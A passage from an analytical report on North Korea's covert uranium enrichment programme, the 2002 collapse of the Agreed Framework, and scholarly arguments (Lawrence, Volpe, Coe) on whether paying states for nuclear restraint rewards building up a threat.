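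| 2001 | North Korea buys centrifuge materials in large quantities | Disputed: the CIA reported it, but Harrison questioned how much had arrived |
| Early 2000s | A Russian company supplies enough tubes for 2,700 P-2 centrifuges | Documented: North Korea gave the United States some of the tubes in 2007. The exact date is estimated |
| Summer 2002 | US intelligence agencies conclude that North Korea has a secret enrichment programme | Judgement documented; size of the programme disputed |
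| April 2003 | French, German and Egyptian authorities stop 22 tons of aluminium tubes on their way to North Korea | Documented |

The start date is the least certain of these and matters a good deal. If Khan was right, North Korea was already learning to enrich uranium while it negotiated the plutonium freeze, or shortly before. The CIA's date would mean that it turned to enrichment some years into the agreement. An article in the Foreign Service Journal (2005), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, dated the first centrifuge purchases to soon after 1997 and described the effort as a pilot programme until 2001. The UN panel reasoned that countries have usually needed 10 to 20 years to get from early research to an industrial pilot plant, so a plant that existed in 2010 implied a start in the 1990s. All three dates fit that estimate, so it does not help to choose between them.

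Physical evidence supports the 2001 shipment. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it told the IAEA about three cylinders of UF6 that it had bought through Khan's network. The agency established that all three had passed through North Korea. After sampling the contents, it concluded that the natural uranium in the largest cylinder very likely came from there, according to the Foreign Policy Association, which quoted the agency's September 2011 findings. If so, North Korea had an undeclared plant for making UF6 before 2001. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, noted that the agency had never before addressed the matter so directly.

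It is less clear what North Korea gave in return for Khan's help. The UN panel thought North Korea might have traded ballistic missile technology for a starter kit of centrifuges. Musharraf, while still president, denied any such exchange and said Pakistan had paid money for North Korean missiles.

### Why the inspectors did not find it

The freeze worked because everyone knew where the reactors were. An enrichment programme is easier to hide because it needs only a chemical plant to turn natural uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a hall for the centrifuges and a steady supply of electricity.

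An enrichment hall does not have to be large. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* gives about 0.7 square metres of floor per centrifuge for the original hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and less for newer halls. At that density, 2,000 centrifuges would fit into 1,400 square metres, about a fifth of a football pitch. Satellites could show that the reactor at Yongbyon was idle, but The Foreign Service Journal pointed out that they could not monitor enrichment sites in unknown places.

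Inspectors never had full safeguards access during the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). Harrison noted that they had no right to search for undeclared facilities until the reactor project was well advanced, a stage it never reached. North Korea could therefore build centrifuges elsewhere without disturbing the seals and cameras at Yongbyon. Pollack found that, as late as 2001, senior US officials were acknowledging that North Korea had kept its obligations.

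North Korea's purchases revealed the programme. A centrifuge plant needs high-strength tubes, frequency converters, vacuum pumps and precise machine tools, and relatively few companies make them to the required standard. But purchases are better evidence of what a country wants to build than of what it has built, and they give little indication of where. In *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003), the consultant Fred McGoldrick looked for ways North Korea could freeze its enrichment work. He had to assume that it would decide to do so and would invite inspectors in, because outsiders had not identified a site themselves.

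### Kelly's meeting in Pyongyang

In early October 2002 James Kelly, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told North Korean officials in Pyongyang, without giving detailed evidence, that the United States knew of an enrichment programme. He said relations could not improve until they verifiably dismantled it.

According to State Department officials, the North Koreans first denied the charge. At a later meeting the first vice foreign minister, Kang Sok Ju, reportedly admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. He also claimed a sovereign right to develop nuclear weapons and "more powerful things as well". Kelly understood him to have acknowledged the enrichment programme.

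North Korea later denied that Kang had admitted anything. Its foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun, said Kang had been deliberately ambiguous. By Paek's account, Kang said that North Korea was "entitled" to have such a programme, or an even more powerful one, to deter an American attack, and to neither confirm nor deny what it had, as the United States does with its own weapons.

The two accounts agree on much, including the remark about something more powerful. They differ on whether Kang said that North Korea had a programme or that it had a right to one, a distinction that translation could easily blur. Kang would also have had a reason to blur it. A North Korean general told Harrison in April 2004 that keeping the world guessing about highly enriched uranium "strengthens our deterrent posture". North Korean diplomats gave inconsistent answers that year. In April one denied that the country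 had any enrichment programme, and in August another said it was entitled to one for peaceful purposes.

Even on the American account, Kang gave no location and no number of centrifuges. At most he confirmed that a programme existed.

### The argument over its size

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, possibly as soon as the mid-2000s. Selig Harrison, a journalist and Korea specialist who had visited the country eight times, challenged this in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2005. He accepted that North Korea had tried to buy centrifuge equipment, but argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact, much as it had with Iraq.

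Part of Harrison's argument was about quantities. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, estimated that 1,300 good centrifuges would take three years to make the 60 kilograms of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb. A plant that size would need hundreds of frequency converters, but investigators knew only of attempts to buy two in 1999 and three in 2003. Authorities had stopped the 22 tons of tubes, the first part of a 200-ton order, and Harrison had seen no evidence that any of the order had arrived.

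He also doubted that North Korea could run such a plant. The country's electricity supply was unreliable, and centrifuges must spin without interruption. Their rotors corrode and break, so the operators would need hundreds of spares. Robert Alvarez, a former US Department of Energy adviser who had visited North Korea during the freeze, thought its engineers would struggle with anything so complicated.

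Harrison therefore suspected that North Korea had cut back its plans. It might have had a small pilot project, or have been trying to make low-enriched uranium, which contains a few per cent uranium-235 and fuels light-water reactors. The contract with KEDO promised fuel only at first, and North Korea, which had its own uranium ore, might not have wanted to depend on foreign fuel permanently.

The State Department gave Harrison some encouragement. In *Crafting Intelligence* (2005), he said that its formal reply to his article mentioned only a "uranium enrichment program" and dropped the claim that the program was military. But his case had less independent support than it might seem, because, as the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis observed in *North Korea*, Harrison drew heavily on Pollack's reading of the public intelligence estimates.

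Mitchell Reiss, recently the State Department's director of policy planning, and Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the Agreed Framework, replied to Harrison in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs* with an article called "Dead to Rights". According to Talking Points Memo's *In December we brought*, they rejected almost all of Harrison's points, particularly his account of the technical questions that determine what outsiders can know. Gallucci's involvement mattered because he had no obvious wish to see his own agreement discredited.

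Harrison's distinction between fuel and weapons uranium was the weakest part of his case. The same centrifuges can make either, and the UN panel noted that operators can readily reconfigure a fuel plant to make weapons-grade material. Enriching natural uranium to the 3.5 per cent that a power reactor uses takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. His doubts about how much equipment North Korea had were more reasonable, given what was public in early 2005.

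### What came out later

American officials soon shared some of those doubts. In March 2007, Lewis (2007) cited statements in which Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, and Christopher Hill, the chief US negotiator, conceded that the intelligence on enrichment was weak. They were still confident that North Korea had bought centrifuge equipment, but much less sure what it had done with it.

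In the same year, North Korea gave the United States some aluminium tubes. The UN panel traced them to the Russian delivery, which had contained enough tubes for 2,700 centrifuges. Harrison had been right about the shipment that authorities stopped in 2003, but a different supplier's shipment had reached North Korea.

In November 2010, North Korea showed an enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker of Stanford University, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He saw 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, in a modern hall at Yongbyon, but could not confirm that they were running. The chief engineer told him that the plant was making uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent for a small light-water reactor that North Korea was building. The engineer put the plant's capacity at 8,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment work) a year. Hecker calculated that this would yield about two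 tonnes of reactor fuel, or 25 to 33 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two bombs.

The hall was inside the plant that had made fuel rods, one of the five facilities frozen in 1994. North Korea could only have installed the centrifuges after inspectors left in April 2009, which gave it about 19 months. The UN panel thought it unrealistic that engineers could have developed the whole programme in that time. It strongly believed that they had first built and tested such centrifuges at a secret site, then moved or copied them.

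The IAEA's view of Kangson supports this. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency judged that North Korea built the Kangson complex before the Yongbyon plant, and that this order fitted the programme's likely development. Kangson may therefore be the sort of hidden site the panel had in mind, but its existence does not show that centrifuges were running there in 2002.

North Korea no longer hides the programme and has greatly expanded it. It began another building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the exterior by early June 2025, according to CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute that studies satellite images. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that the building resembled the Kangson plant (UN News, 2025). In June 2026 state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant.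 Davenport (2026) wrote in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that the plant was probably the new Yongbyon building. Kim said that North Korea had more than doubled its capacity to make weapons-grade material in five years.

In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA estimated that the new plant could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors. It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January (The Star, *New nuclear facilities emerge*, 2026). But the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges the new plant held or how well they worked (Financial News, 2026). Grossi told the agency's board on 18 November that North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to its original Yongbyon plant, which Hecker had visited. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a third suspected location, Kusong. South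 Korea's unification minister had claimed in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026).

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, has estimated North Korea's total enrichment capacity at 90,900 separative work units a year, or about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is 11 times the capacity the engineer described to Hecker, and would be enough for 15 bombs a year at 25 kilograms each. VERTIC had to make the estimate from outside the country because the IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009.

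### Did North Korea break the agreement?

North Korea broke the terms of the agreement, though not those on the freeze. It had promised to take steps towards carrying out the 1992 declaration, which banned all enrichment facilities, including those for reactor fuel. Harrison himself accepted that North Korea had "technically" violated the Agreed Framework. Two dozen sample machines were arguably not a facility, but buying tubes for thousands of centrifuges is hard to reconcile with the promise. The uranium that went to Libya probably also put North Korea in breach of its duty to declare its nuclear material, although the two sides disagreed about how much of that duty applied during the freeze.

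The enrichment programme very probably broke the purpose of the agreement too. Washington had made the deal to stop North Korea from producing material for more bombs, and a second, secret source would have let it continue. Harrison's explanation, that the uranium was for reactor fuel, fits poorly with the scale of the purchases. At the performance Hecker was told about, 2,700 centrifuges could make less than three tonnes of fuel a year, while the two KEDO reactors would have needed about 40 tonnes. The same machines could have made 34 to 45 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs and perhaps slightly more. North Korea could still have intended a small plant as the start of a fuel industry, and the 1992 ban would have given it a reason to hide even that. Nobody has produced a North Korean document that settles the question.

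The programme was small in 2002, but North Korea had large plans for it. The CIA thought in November 2002 that the plant was at least three years from operating, and there is no public evidence that North Korea had made any weapons-grade uranium by then. The Russian tubes suggest that the agency was roughly right about the scale of the intended plant. It seems to have expected the plant to start too early, unless one at Kangson or elsewhere was running well before Hecker's visit.

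## Why did the agreement collapse?

The Agreed Framework collapsed little more than three months after Kelly's visit to Pyongyang in October 2002. North Korea had broken its promise on enrichment, but both governments could have responded differently. Scholars and former officials still disagree about why North Korea started the secret programme, and therefore about whether the payments influenced that decision.

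### From the oil cut-off to the end of the reactors

Once the accusation was public, officials in Washington argued in the press about whether to keep the agreement, while the October oil shipment went ahead as planned. On 19 October, senior officials told the *New York Times* that the Agreed Framework "as we know it is dead". Five days later, a State Department official told the *Washington Post* that he was not ready to call it dead. The next day, as Pollack recounts, another official complained to the same paper of "a State Department in revolt".

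On 14 November KEDO's executive board, made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, suspended oil shipments from December. Deliveries would resume only if North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle its enrichment programme completely (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). North Korea replied a week later that the United States had caused the agreement to collapse, since the oil was the only promise the Americans had ever kept.

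| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart the frozen plants and resume building the two larger reactors |
| 13 December | It asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21–24 December | It removes or disables them at the reactor, the fuel pond, the fuel-rod plant and the reprocessing plant |
| 27 December | It says it will expel the inspectors, who report 2,000 fresh fuel rods already in the reactor |
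| 31 December | The inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day |
| 21 November 2003 | KEDO announces a one-year suspension of the reactor project from 1 December |
| 31 May 2006 | KEDO terminates the project |

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993, before it suspended its first withdrawal. It said it was restarting its small reactor because of an energy shortage, although the reactor supplied no electricity to the grid.

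KEDO stopped the oil because of a uranium plant that the CIA estimated was at least three years from operating. This ended a freeze that had held back plutonium production for eight years. North Korea soon reprocessed its spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for three to six bombs. North Korea chose to expel the inspectors, but Washington had agreed in 1994 to trade oil for the freeze, and it stopped the oil without any other arrangement to restrain the plutonium programme or any better view of the centrifuges.

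KEDO blamed the termination on North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to carry out its part of the supply contract. But the US government had given up on the reactors well before then. According to the Arms Control Association, a State Department spokesperson said there was "no future for the project" days before KEDO announced the suspension in 2003.

### The choices in Washington

The Bush administration was divided over North Korea from the start. Some officials thought its leaders might trade away important weapons if offered enough, while others wanted to leave the Agreed Framework and work towards regime change. The Arms Control Association traces the second position to a belief that North Korea would neither keep agreements nor ever give up its nuclear capabilities. In March 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the administration would "pick up where President Clinton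 left off", but Bush contradicted him the next day.

A policy review in June 2001 kept the agreement but asked North Korea for more, including limits on its missiles and a less threatening army. In January 2002 Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". A leaked nuclear planning document then listed it among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against, although the United States had promised in the Agreed Framework to give formal assurances that it would not do so. Oil deliveries continued, however, and Powell acknowledged that North Korea was keeping its commitments under the agreement.

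Even the intelligence findings of summer 2002 did not immediately change this policy. Powell knew of them when he met North Korea's foreign minister in Brunei on 31 July. A week later, the American envoy Charles Pritchard visited the reactor site as workers poured the first concrete. Pollack suggests that officials may have seen no urgency because North Korea was years from a working enrichment plant, or may not have wanted a distraction from Iraq.

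Japan's diplomacy with North Korea then forced Washington to act. In late August, Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, told a visiting American official that he was about to go to Pyongyang. North Korea might soon gain a new relationship with Japan, and probably Japanese aid, without any penalty for its centrifuges. Washington announced Kelly's trip a week after Koizumi's summit.

Kelly's instructions left him no room to bargain. Pollack found no evidence that the United States had asked North Korea to explain the findings, or had taken them to the IAEA, before Kelly's trip. On 25 October North Korea publicly offered to settle American concerns if the United States recognised its sovereignty, signed a non-aggression treaty and did not hinder its economic development. It did not explicitly ask for money. The administration would not negotiate, arguing that even a direct response would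 reward North Korea for breaking its commitments.

John Bolton, then the under-secretary of state for arms control, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the agreement. His remark is good evidence that at least one senior official wanted the agreement to end and saw the intelligence as his chance, but it has no bearing on whether the intelligence was true.

The Clinton administration had handled a similar suspicion differently. In 1998 American intelligence feared that North Korea was building a secret underground plutonium plant at Kumchang-ri. North Korea demanded payment for a visit. American negotiators refused to pay directly, but the United States greatly increased food aid after its inspectors visited in May 1999 and found no nuclear activity. The administration also kept the agreement going when it received scattered reports of enrichment in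 1999 and 2000. Bush's officials had stronger evidence of enrichment, and so more reason to act, but they could have pressed North Korea about it while the oil shipments and plutonium inspections continued, as Clinton's officials had done over Kumchang-ri.

### Cheating, retaliation or insurance

In *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), Christopher Lawrence, who studies technology and international affairs at Georgetown University, sorts the usual explanations into two camps. One camp holds that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons above all and meant to cheat from the start, agreeing to the freeze to buy time while it found another route to them. Lawrence cites Pollack's *No Exit* (2011) as an example. Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, who both negotiated with North Korea for the United States, told him that North Korean cheating was the sole cause of the collapse.

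In a 2003 article, Pollack blamed both governments. He wrote that North Korean scientists had "contravened or skirted" their country's obligations, but that neither government saw a compelling reason to save the agreement. The intelligence gave both an opportunity to abandon it.

Lawrence thinks it would have made little sense for North Korea to plan to cheat. In 1993 it had a working plutonium programme and had done only modest studies of centrifuges, so it would have been giving up a faster route to a bomb for a slower one. This argument overstates what North Korea gave up at first, because it kept the spent fuel and a usable reprocessing plant. However, it lost the two larger reactors for good. In 2010 a North Korean official, Ri Yong-ho, told Hecker they had decayed into "heaps of scrap metal". Lawrence reckons that by the time the agreement collapsed, North Korea had lost more than 98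 per cent of its emerging capacity to produce plutonium, which is a lot to give up if the only aim was delay.

The other camp accepts that North Korea cheated but says the United States did too, by failing to deliver on time. Lawrence cites the political scientist David Kang for this view. An article from the Arms Control Association describes North Korea as "playing tit-for-tat", cooperating when Washington cooperated and retaliating when Washington broke its word. An article on the History News Network argues that the most important American promise, above the oil and the reactors, was to move towards normal relations.

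There is plenty of evidence that Washington carried out its side of the agreement badly. Quinones (2006), in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, recalls the funding problem from inside the State Department. Gallucci had told Congress in November 1994 that South Korea and Japan would pay. When Quinones went to Congress the following March to explain why the spent-fuel work needed money, a senior House aide dismissed him, saying Congress had already been told that no American money would be needed. The first oil shipment had gone ahead only because the Defense Department found $5 million for it.

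By August 1997, according to Quinones, North Korea's foreign ministry was telling American diplomats it was running out of patience. Its officials said Kim Jong Il was listening more to his generals than to his diplomats. They repeatedly asked for the US president or secretary of state to support the agreement in public.

Retaliation explains North Korea's open behaviour fairly well. North Korea suspended its missile tests in September 1999, after the Clinton administration had offered serious talks, and announced the restart of its reactor within a month of losing the oil. But retaliation explains the centrifuges badly, because North Korea kept them secret, and retaliation can only make the other side behave better if the other side knows about it.

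A secret programme makes more sense as a hedge. North Korea may have kept most of the agreement while preparing for it to fail, and it had good reasons to doubt its partners. South Korea's president in 1994, Kim Young-sam, believed that isolation would soon bring down the North Korean regime, and many Republicans in Congress agreed. In October 2002 North Korea's foreign ministry accused the United States of failing to carry out its obligations because Washington expected North Korea to collapse "sooner or later". A hedging government would also want secrecy, since it would lose the oil if anyone found out.

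Planned cheating and hedging would look almost the same from outside. The difference is whether North Korea would have given up its centrifuges if the reactors had arrived on time and relations had become normal. Nobody can test that, because neither happened.

### Lawrence's case that the reactors were a commitment

Lawrence accepts the hedging explanation but makes it part of a larger argument about what the agreement was for. He sees the reactors as a way to make normal relations between the two countries physically hard to undo, and he rejects the usual picture of them as a bribe.

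North Korea's only leverage was its plutonium programme. If it dismantled the programme in return for promises of friendship, the United States would have little reason to keep them. A written guarantee could not solve this, but a light-water reactor might have helped by giving both sides a reason to keep cooperating. Construction makes up about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the builders spend billions before the reactor produces anything and then wait decades to get their money back. They also have a stake in its safety, because an accident could affect other countries. The owner needs enriched fuel, foreign expertise and international accident insurance, so it would lose its electricity if it fell out with its suppliers.

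Fossil-fuel plants have none of these features. They would have been cheaper and quicker to build, and easier to connect to North Korea's weak grid. If North Korea had wanted only electricity, and the United States had wanted only to buy a freeze, both should have preferred them. Yet North Korea asked for light-water reactors in 1993 and kept asking, although it knew it could not fuel or run them without foreign help. American intelligence analysts noticed officials in Pyongyang arguing about this dependence at the time. Lawrence reviewed 178 declassified American documents from June 1993 to October 1994 and found no sign that the two sides negotiated over replacing the reactors with fossil-fuel plants. A memoir by three American officials mentions only one brief attempt, in August 1994.

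He uses the same reasoning to explain why North Korea fought hard over who would supply the reactors. American and Korean reactors would produce the same electricity, but whoever paid for them would have the most to lose if relations broke down, and North Korea wanted that to be the United States. It also feared that South Korean reactors would be an investment in a future Korea ruled from Seoul. That fear had a basis, as Quinones writes that Kim Young-sam offered to pay for most of the project because he saw it as a way to take control of the process and make North Korea's leaders deal with him.

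American negotiators told Lawrence much the same. Gallucci said the reactors would have meant the United States was "hardwired in". Thomas Fingar, another American official, said he and his colleagues had thought of the reactors as a way to manage the relationship. In 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry called them "a physical guarantee" for building confidence, and did not mention electricity. These statements all come from people who had a reason to present the deal as more than a bribe, and most of the Americans were speaking more than 20 years later.

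Lawrence blames American politics for what followed. At a Senate hearing in January 1995, the committee's chairman, Frank Murkowski, listed "what we get" and "what they get". Senator John McCain objected that North Korea would receive benefits before it had accounted for its past violations. On this view, the project rewarded bad behaviour, so the less it cost the better. Congress barred American money from the reactors, and the administration promised to keep its other costs low. But if the expense made the American commitment believable, every saving weakened that commitment. South Korea and Japan put money into building the reactors, so Bush could abandon the project at little cost to the United States.

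The details support Lawrence's argument less well. He says the United States kept reducing its costs, which is true of the reactors but not of the oil. American payments to KEDO roughly quadrupled between 1996 and 2002. South Korea and Japan had the most to lose if reactor construction stopped, but their sunk costs did not make them defend the agreement, and they too agreed to suspend the oil shipments.

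A more serious problem is that North Korea could have wanted light-water reactors for other reasons. According to Quinones, its request was almost identical to the Soviet Union's 1985 promise to build reactors in return for North Korea joining the NPT. Moscow had even surveyed the same stretch of coast. The Soviet Union was an ally, so North Korea had not needed those reactors to end a hostile relationship. In 1993 North Korea may just have been asking a new supplier for what the old one had failed to deliver. Samore recalled that when the Americans pressed North Korean officials for a reason, the officials answered more or less that Kim Il Sung had said so.

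A government that planned to cheat could also have preferred reactors to coal. Reactors would keep its nuclear engineers employed and give it a civilian reason to enrich uranium. They would also take years to build, and North Korea did not have to open its records to inspectors until much of the work was complete. Lawrence is right that a government eager for electricity would have chosen something faster, but one that wanted to delay inspections had a reason to choose reactors.

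North Korea's conduct on diplomatic relations also fits poorly with his argument. Quinones says that talks on liaison offices went well until December 1994, when North Korean troops shot down an American army helicopter that had strayed across the border. Afterwards North Korea kept blocking the offices, perhaps to get faster progress on the reactors, as Pollack suggests. Still, if normal relations were its main goal, it passed up one of the easiest steps towards them.

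Lawrence shows that electricity alone cannot explain the deal. He explains persuasively why North Korea cared who built the reactors, but he does not show that it would have given up the bomb to get them.

### What the timing can settle

Each explanation implies something about when North Korea should have started enriching uranium and when it should have speeded up.

| Explanation | Expected start | Expected pattern |
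|---|---|---|
| Planned cheating | Before the signing, or as soon as a supplier could be found | Steady growth, whatever Washington did |
| Retaliation | After the first serious delays, so not before 1995 | Faster when Washington broke promises, slower when it kept them |
| Hedging | Whenever North Korea began to doubt the deal, perhaps before signing | A small effort at first, growing with the doubts |
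| Lawrence's account | When the reactor project or the American commitment began to look shaky | Changes that followed the fortunes of the project |

The date North Korea's enrichment programme began would be the best evidence of its motive, but that date is unknown. Khan said he trained North Koreans in 1993 or 1994. If his account is true, the programme did not begin as retaliation for late deliveries. It would also weaken Lawrence's argument, which depends on the programme being dormant until 1997. North Korea could still have been hedging, because a suspicious government might want a fallback before it signed anything.

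If North Korea's uranium enrichment program started in the late 1990s, the timing fits all four explanations. In 1997 KEDO was deep in debt for the oil and North Korean diplomats were complaining, which fits retaliation and hedging. But KEDO also broke ground for the reactors that August, so the commitment was getting stronger in one way and weaker in another. A government that had always meant to cheat might not have found a willing supplier earlier.

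The years 1999 and 2000 are a better test, because American policy improved. South Korea had taken on most of the cost of the reactors, KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999, and the United States eased its sanctions in June 2000. If North Korea was matching American behaviour, its secret work should have slowed, but it received about two dozen centrifuges from Pakistan around 2000. This counts against retaliation and, less strongly, against Lawrence's claim that North Korea's nuclear decisions depended on how well the reactor project was going. It fits hedging better, since a cautious government would not give up its secret work after one good year. The evidence is weakened because nobody knows when North Korea ordered the centrifuges, and it could have made the deal in an earlier, worse year.

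The change of president in January 2001 cannot explain why the programme began. The cylinder that reached Libya only weeks after Bush took office suggests that North Korea was already making uranium hexafluoride under Clinton. North Korean officials nevertheless told Don Oberdorfer, an American journalist who visited in November 2002, that their actions were a response to the Bush administration's hostility. The agreement itself was in trouble well before Bush took office. Quinones thought it was close to collapse by 1998, and that year USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, described the Korean peninsula as on the brink of another crisis.

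Bush's policies could still have led North Korea to expand the programme. The CIA reported that North Korea began buying centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001, as we would expect if it was hedging. However, any centrifuge programme has to move from buying a few samples to placing bulk orders once its engineers have learned to use the samples. North Korea might have reached that point in 2001 under any American president, and the public evidence does not show whether it placed the large orders before or after relations worsened.

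The timing makes pure retaliation unlikely and shows that Bush did not provoke the programme. It does not show whether North Korea always intended to cheat or was protecting itself in case the United States proved unreliable.

### What the payments did

None of the four explanations is that North Korea enriched uranium because outsiders were paying it to freeze its plutonium. If it meant to cheat, it already wanted the bomb, and any freeze, paid or not, would have given it a reason to look for a route inspectors were not watching. The payments made the delay more comfortable. They also gave North Korea more to lose by admitting what it was doing, so they may have encouraged it to hide a programme it would have wanted anyway.

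If North Korea enriched uranium to retaliate for late payments or to hedge against payments it did not expect to receive, a fully funded agreement would have weakened its reasons to enrich. Lawrence goes further and argues that the United States paid too little of the cost itself for its commitment to be credible.

The payments had their clearest effect when KEDO stopped the oil shipments over the centrifuges and North Korea responded by restarting its plutonium programme. The oil was only a small part of North Korea's energy supply, but North Korean officials had long treated the shipments as a measure of whether Washington was serious. By November 2002 the reactors were years late and the two governments were barely speaking, so the oil was the main benefit North Korea still received for keeping the freeze.

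## Does paying for restraint reward states that build up a threat?

Paying for restraint does reward states that have built up a threat, because a state with no dangerous capability can't be paid to limit it. It is harder to show that states build up threats in order to be paid. North Korea had its first reactor running years before the United States offered it anything to stop, and few governments have followed its example. The incentive is strongest when extra capacity is cheap, each unit earns a set payment, and the builder can get new units counted. Some Russian chemical factories met these conditions, and they increased production of the gas that others were paying them to destroy.

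### When a threat is worth most

Many states have paused for years within reach of a nuclear weapon. Volpe (2015) argues in the political science dissertation *Proliferation Persuasion* that some did so because an unfinished programme gave them something to bargain with. To use it, they had to make a believable threat to build the bomb and a believable promise to stop if someone paid, but strengthening the threat weakens the promise.

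A state that cannot yet make plutonium or enriched uranium has little to threaten others with, and they can still stop it. In 1975 South Korea had contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant. The United States warned that the whole security relationship was in doubt, and South Korea cancelled the French contract. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country could make bomb material.

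Once a state can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, others have to take its threat to build a weapon seriously. Volpe thinks this threat can work better than a threat to use a finished weapon. Few would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a minor demand, because it would have to start the war itself. To act on a threat to build, a government only has to continue its growing programme, which leaves the other side to choose between paying it to stop, attacking, and living with a new nuclear power.

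But the other side is paying for a promise to stop, and that promise becomes less believable as the programme advances. If a state needs two years to make a bomb, others have time to notice and respond, but a state that needs only two weeks could take the payment and finish the weapon before anyone acted. To be believed, it would have to give up more equipment and admit more inspectors. The programme also becomes harder to give up as engineers learn to run it and officials and officers come to depend on its budget.

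Volpe concludes that a state has the most leverage when it has just become able to make bomb material. Its position worsens once it has a bomb's worth, or could make that much quickly. In a later article, *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017), he compared South Korea, Japan and North Korea and found the best moment at the same technical stage each time. The dissertation sorts the main cases like this:

| | Believable promise to stop | Weak promise to stop |
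|---|---|---|
| **Moderate threat** | The payer usually agrees: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972, North Korea in 1994, Libya in 2003 | Talks stall: Japan in 1964, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 |
| **Severe threat** | A deal is possible but costs the builder a lot: Iran in 2013 | The payer turns to punishment: North Korea in 2006, Iran in 2009 |

Japan bargained with an ally, the United States. It started its first home-built reactor in 1962 and began work on a commercial reprocessing plant two years later. The prime minister, Eisaku Sato, wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which it had held since the Second World War. In private talks he linked the island's return to whether Japan would stay without nuclear weapons. Japan regained Okinawa in 1972 and kept its promise, even as it expanded its nuclear industry. Volpe explains that a majority in Japan's parliament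 came to depend on the benefits of staying non-nuclear, and that foreign suppliers could have punished Japan's power industry if it had built a bomb. The United States therefore made one large concession and did not have to keep making new ones to maintain Japan's restraint.

North Korea was bargaining with an enemy, the United States. Its reprocessing plant was operational by 1991 at the latest, and in 1993 its diplomats offered to give up the weapons programme for political and economic concessions. The talks repeatedly stalled until July 1994 because North Korea made serious threats but promised little in return. In Volpe's view, its promise became believable in the Agreed Framework because the country accepted a freeze and badly needed the energy it would lose by breaking that freeze.

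By February 2007 North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and American negotiators offered it rewards in stages for disabling the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. It took some of the first steps, then stopped. A former senior American official told Volpe that North Korea seemed to decide "the juice was not worth the squeeze". One possible reason is that it had always wanted the bomb, in which case, Volpe concedes, his theory would not apply. The other is that too many powerful people had come to depend on the programme for the leadership to trade it away.

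The 1994 case fits the theory less neatly than the table suggests. If American estimates of North Korea's past reprocessing were right, the country already had more than a bomb's worth of separated plutonium. By Volpe's dividing line this was a severe threat, yet North Korea got its best offer. Either the estimates were wrong or a state keeps its leverage longer than Volpe allows.

In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues for "buying out" nuclear latency among American allies and partners with packages designed for each country. He also accepts that states rarely take on the cost and risk of enrichment or reprocessing just to have something to trade. They usually start for other reasons and discover the bargaining value later. If he is right, payments reward a build-up only up to a point, and payers should make their offers early.

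### Waiting for a better offer

An early offer may fail if the state thinks it can get more by waiting. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled this problem mathematically in a chapter of Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012). In the model, a weaker state works towards a bomb in two stages, roughly learning to make bomb material and then making the weapon. A stronger state monitors its progress with imperfect intelligence and can offer concessions or attack in each period.

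In the model, a deal is possible only if there would be some risk of war without one, because any payment has to come out of what the two sides save by agreeing, and war is the only waste they can avoid. If the stronger state would never attack, it does better to offer little and hope the programme takes a long time. This can be true even when it could afford to buy the programme out.

Once the weaker state has reached the second stage, and both sides know it, a deal also has to satisfy this condition:

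[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × C ≥ λ × S

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it. C is the two sides' combined losses from a war, and S is how much the weapon would shift the balance of power. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because monitors catch it or because the weapon appears.

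Suppose the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success and monitors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. Cheating then comes to light 60 per cent of the time. If war would bring a loss equal to 6 per cent of what the two sides are arguing over, the expected penalty is 3.6 per cent. If the weapon would shift 15 per cent of the stakes to the cheating state, the expected gain is 3 per cent, so the deal holds. With only a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty falls to about 2.2 per cent and the deal fails.

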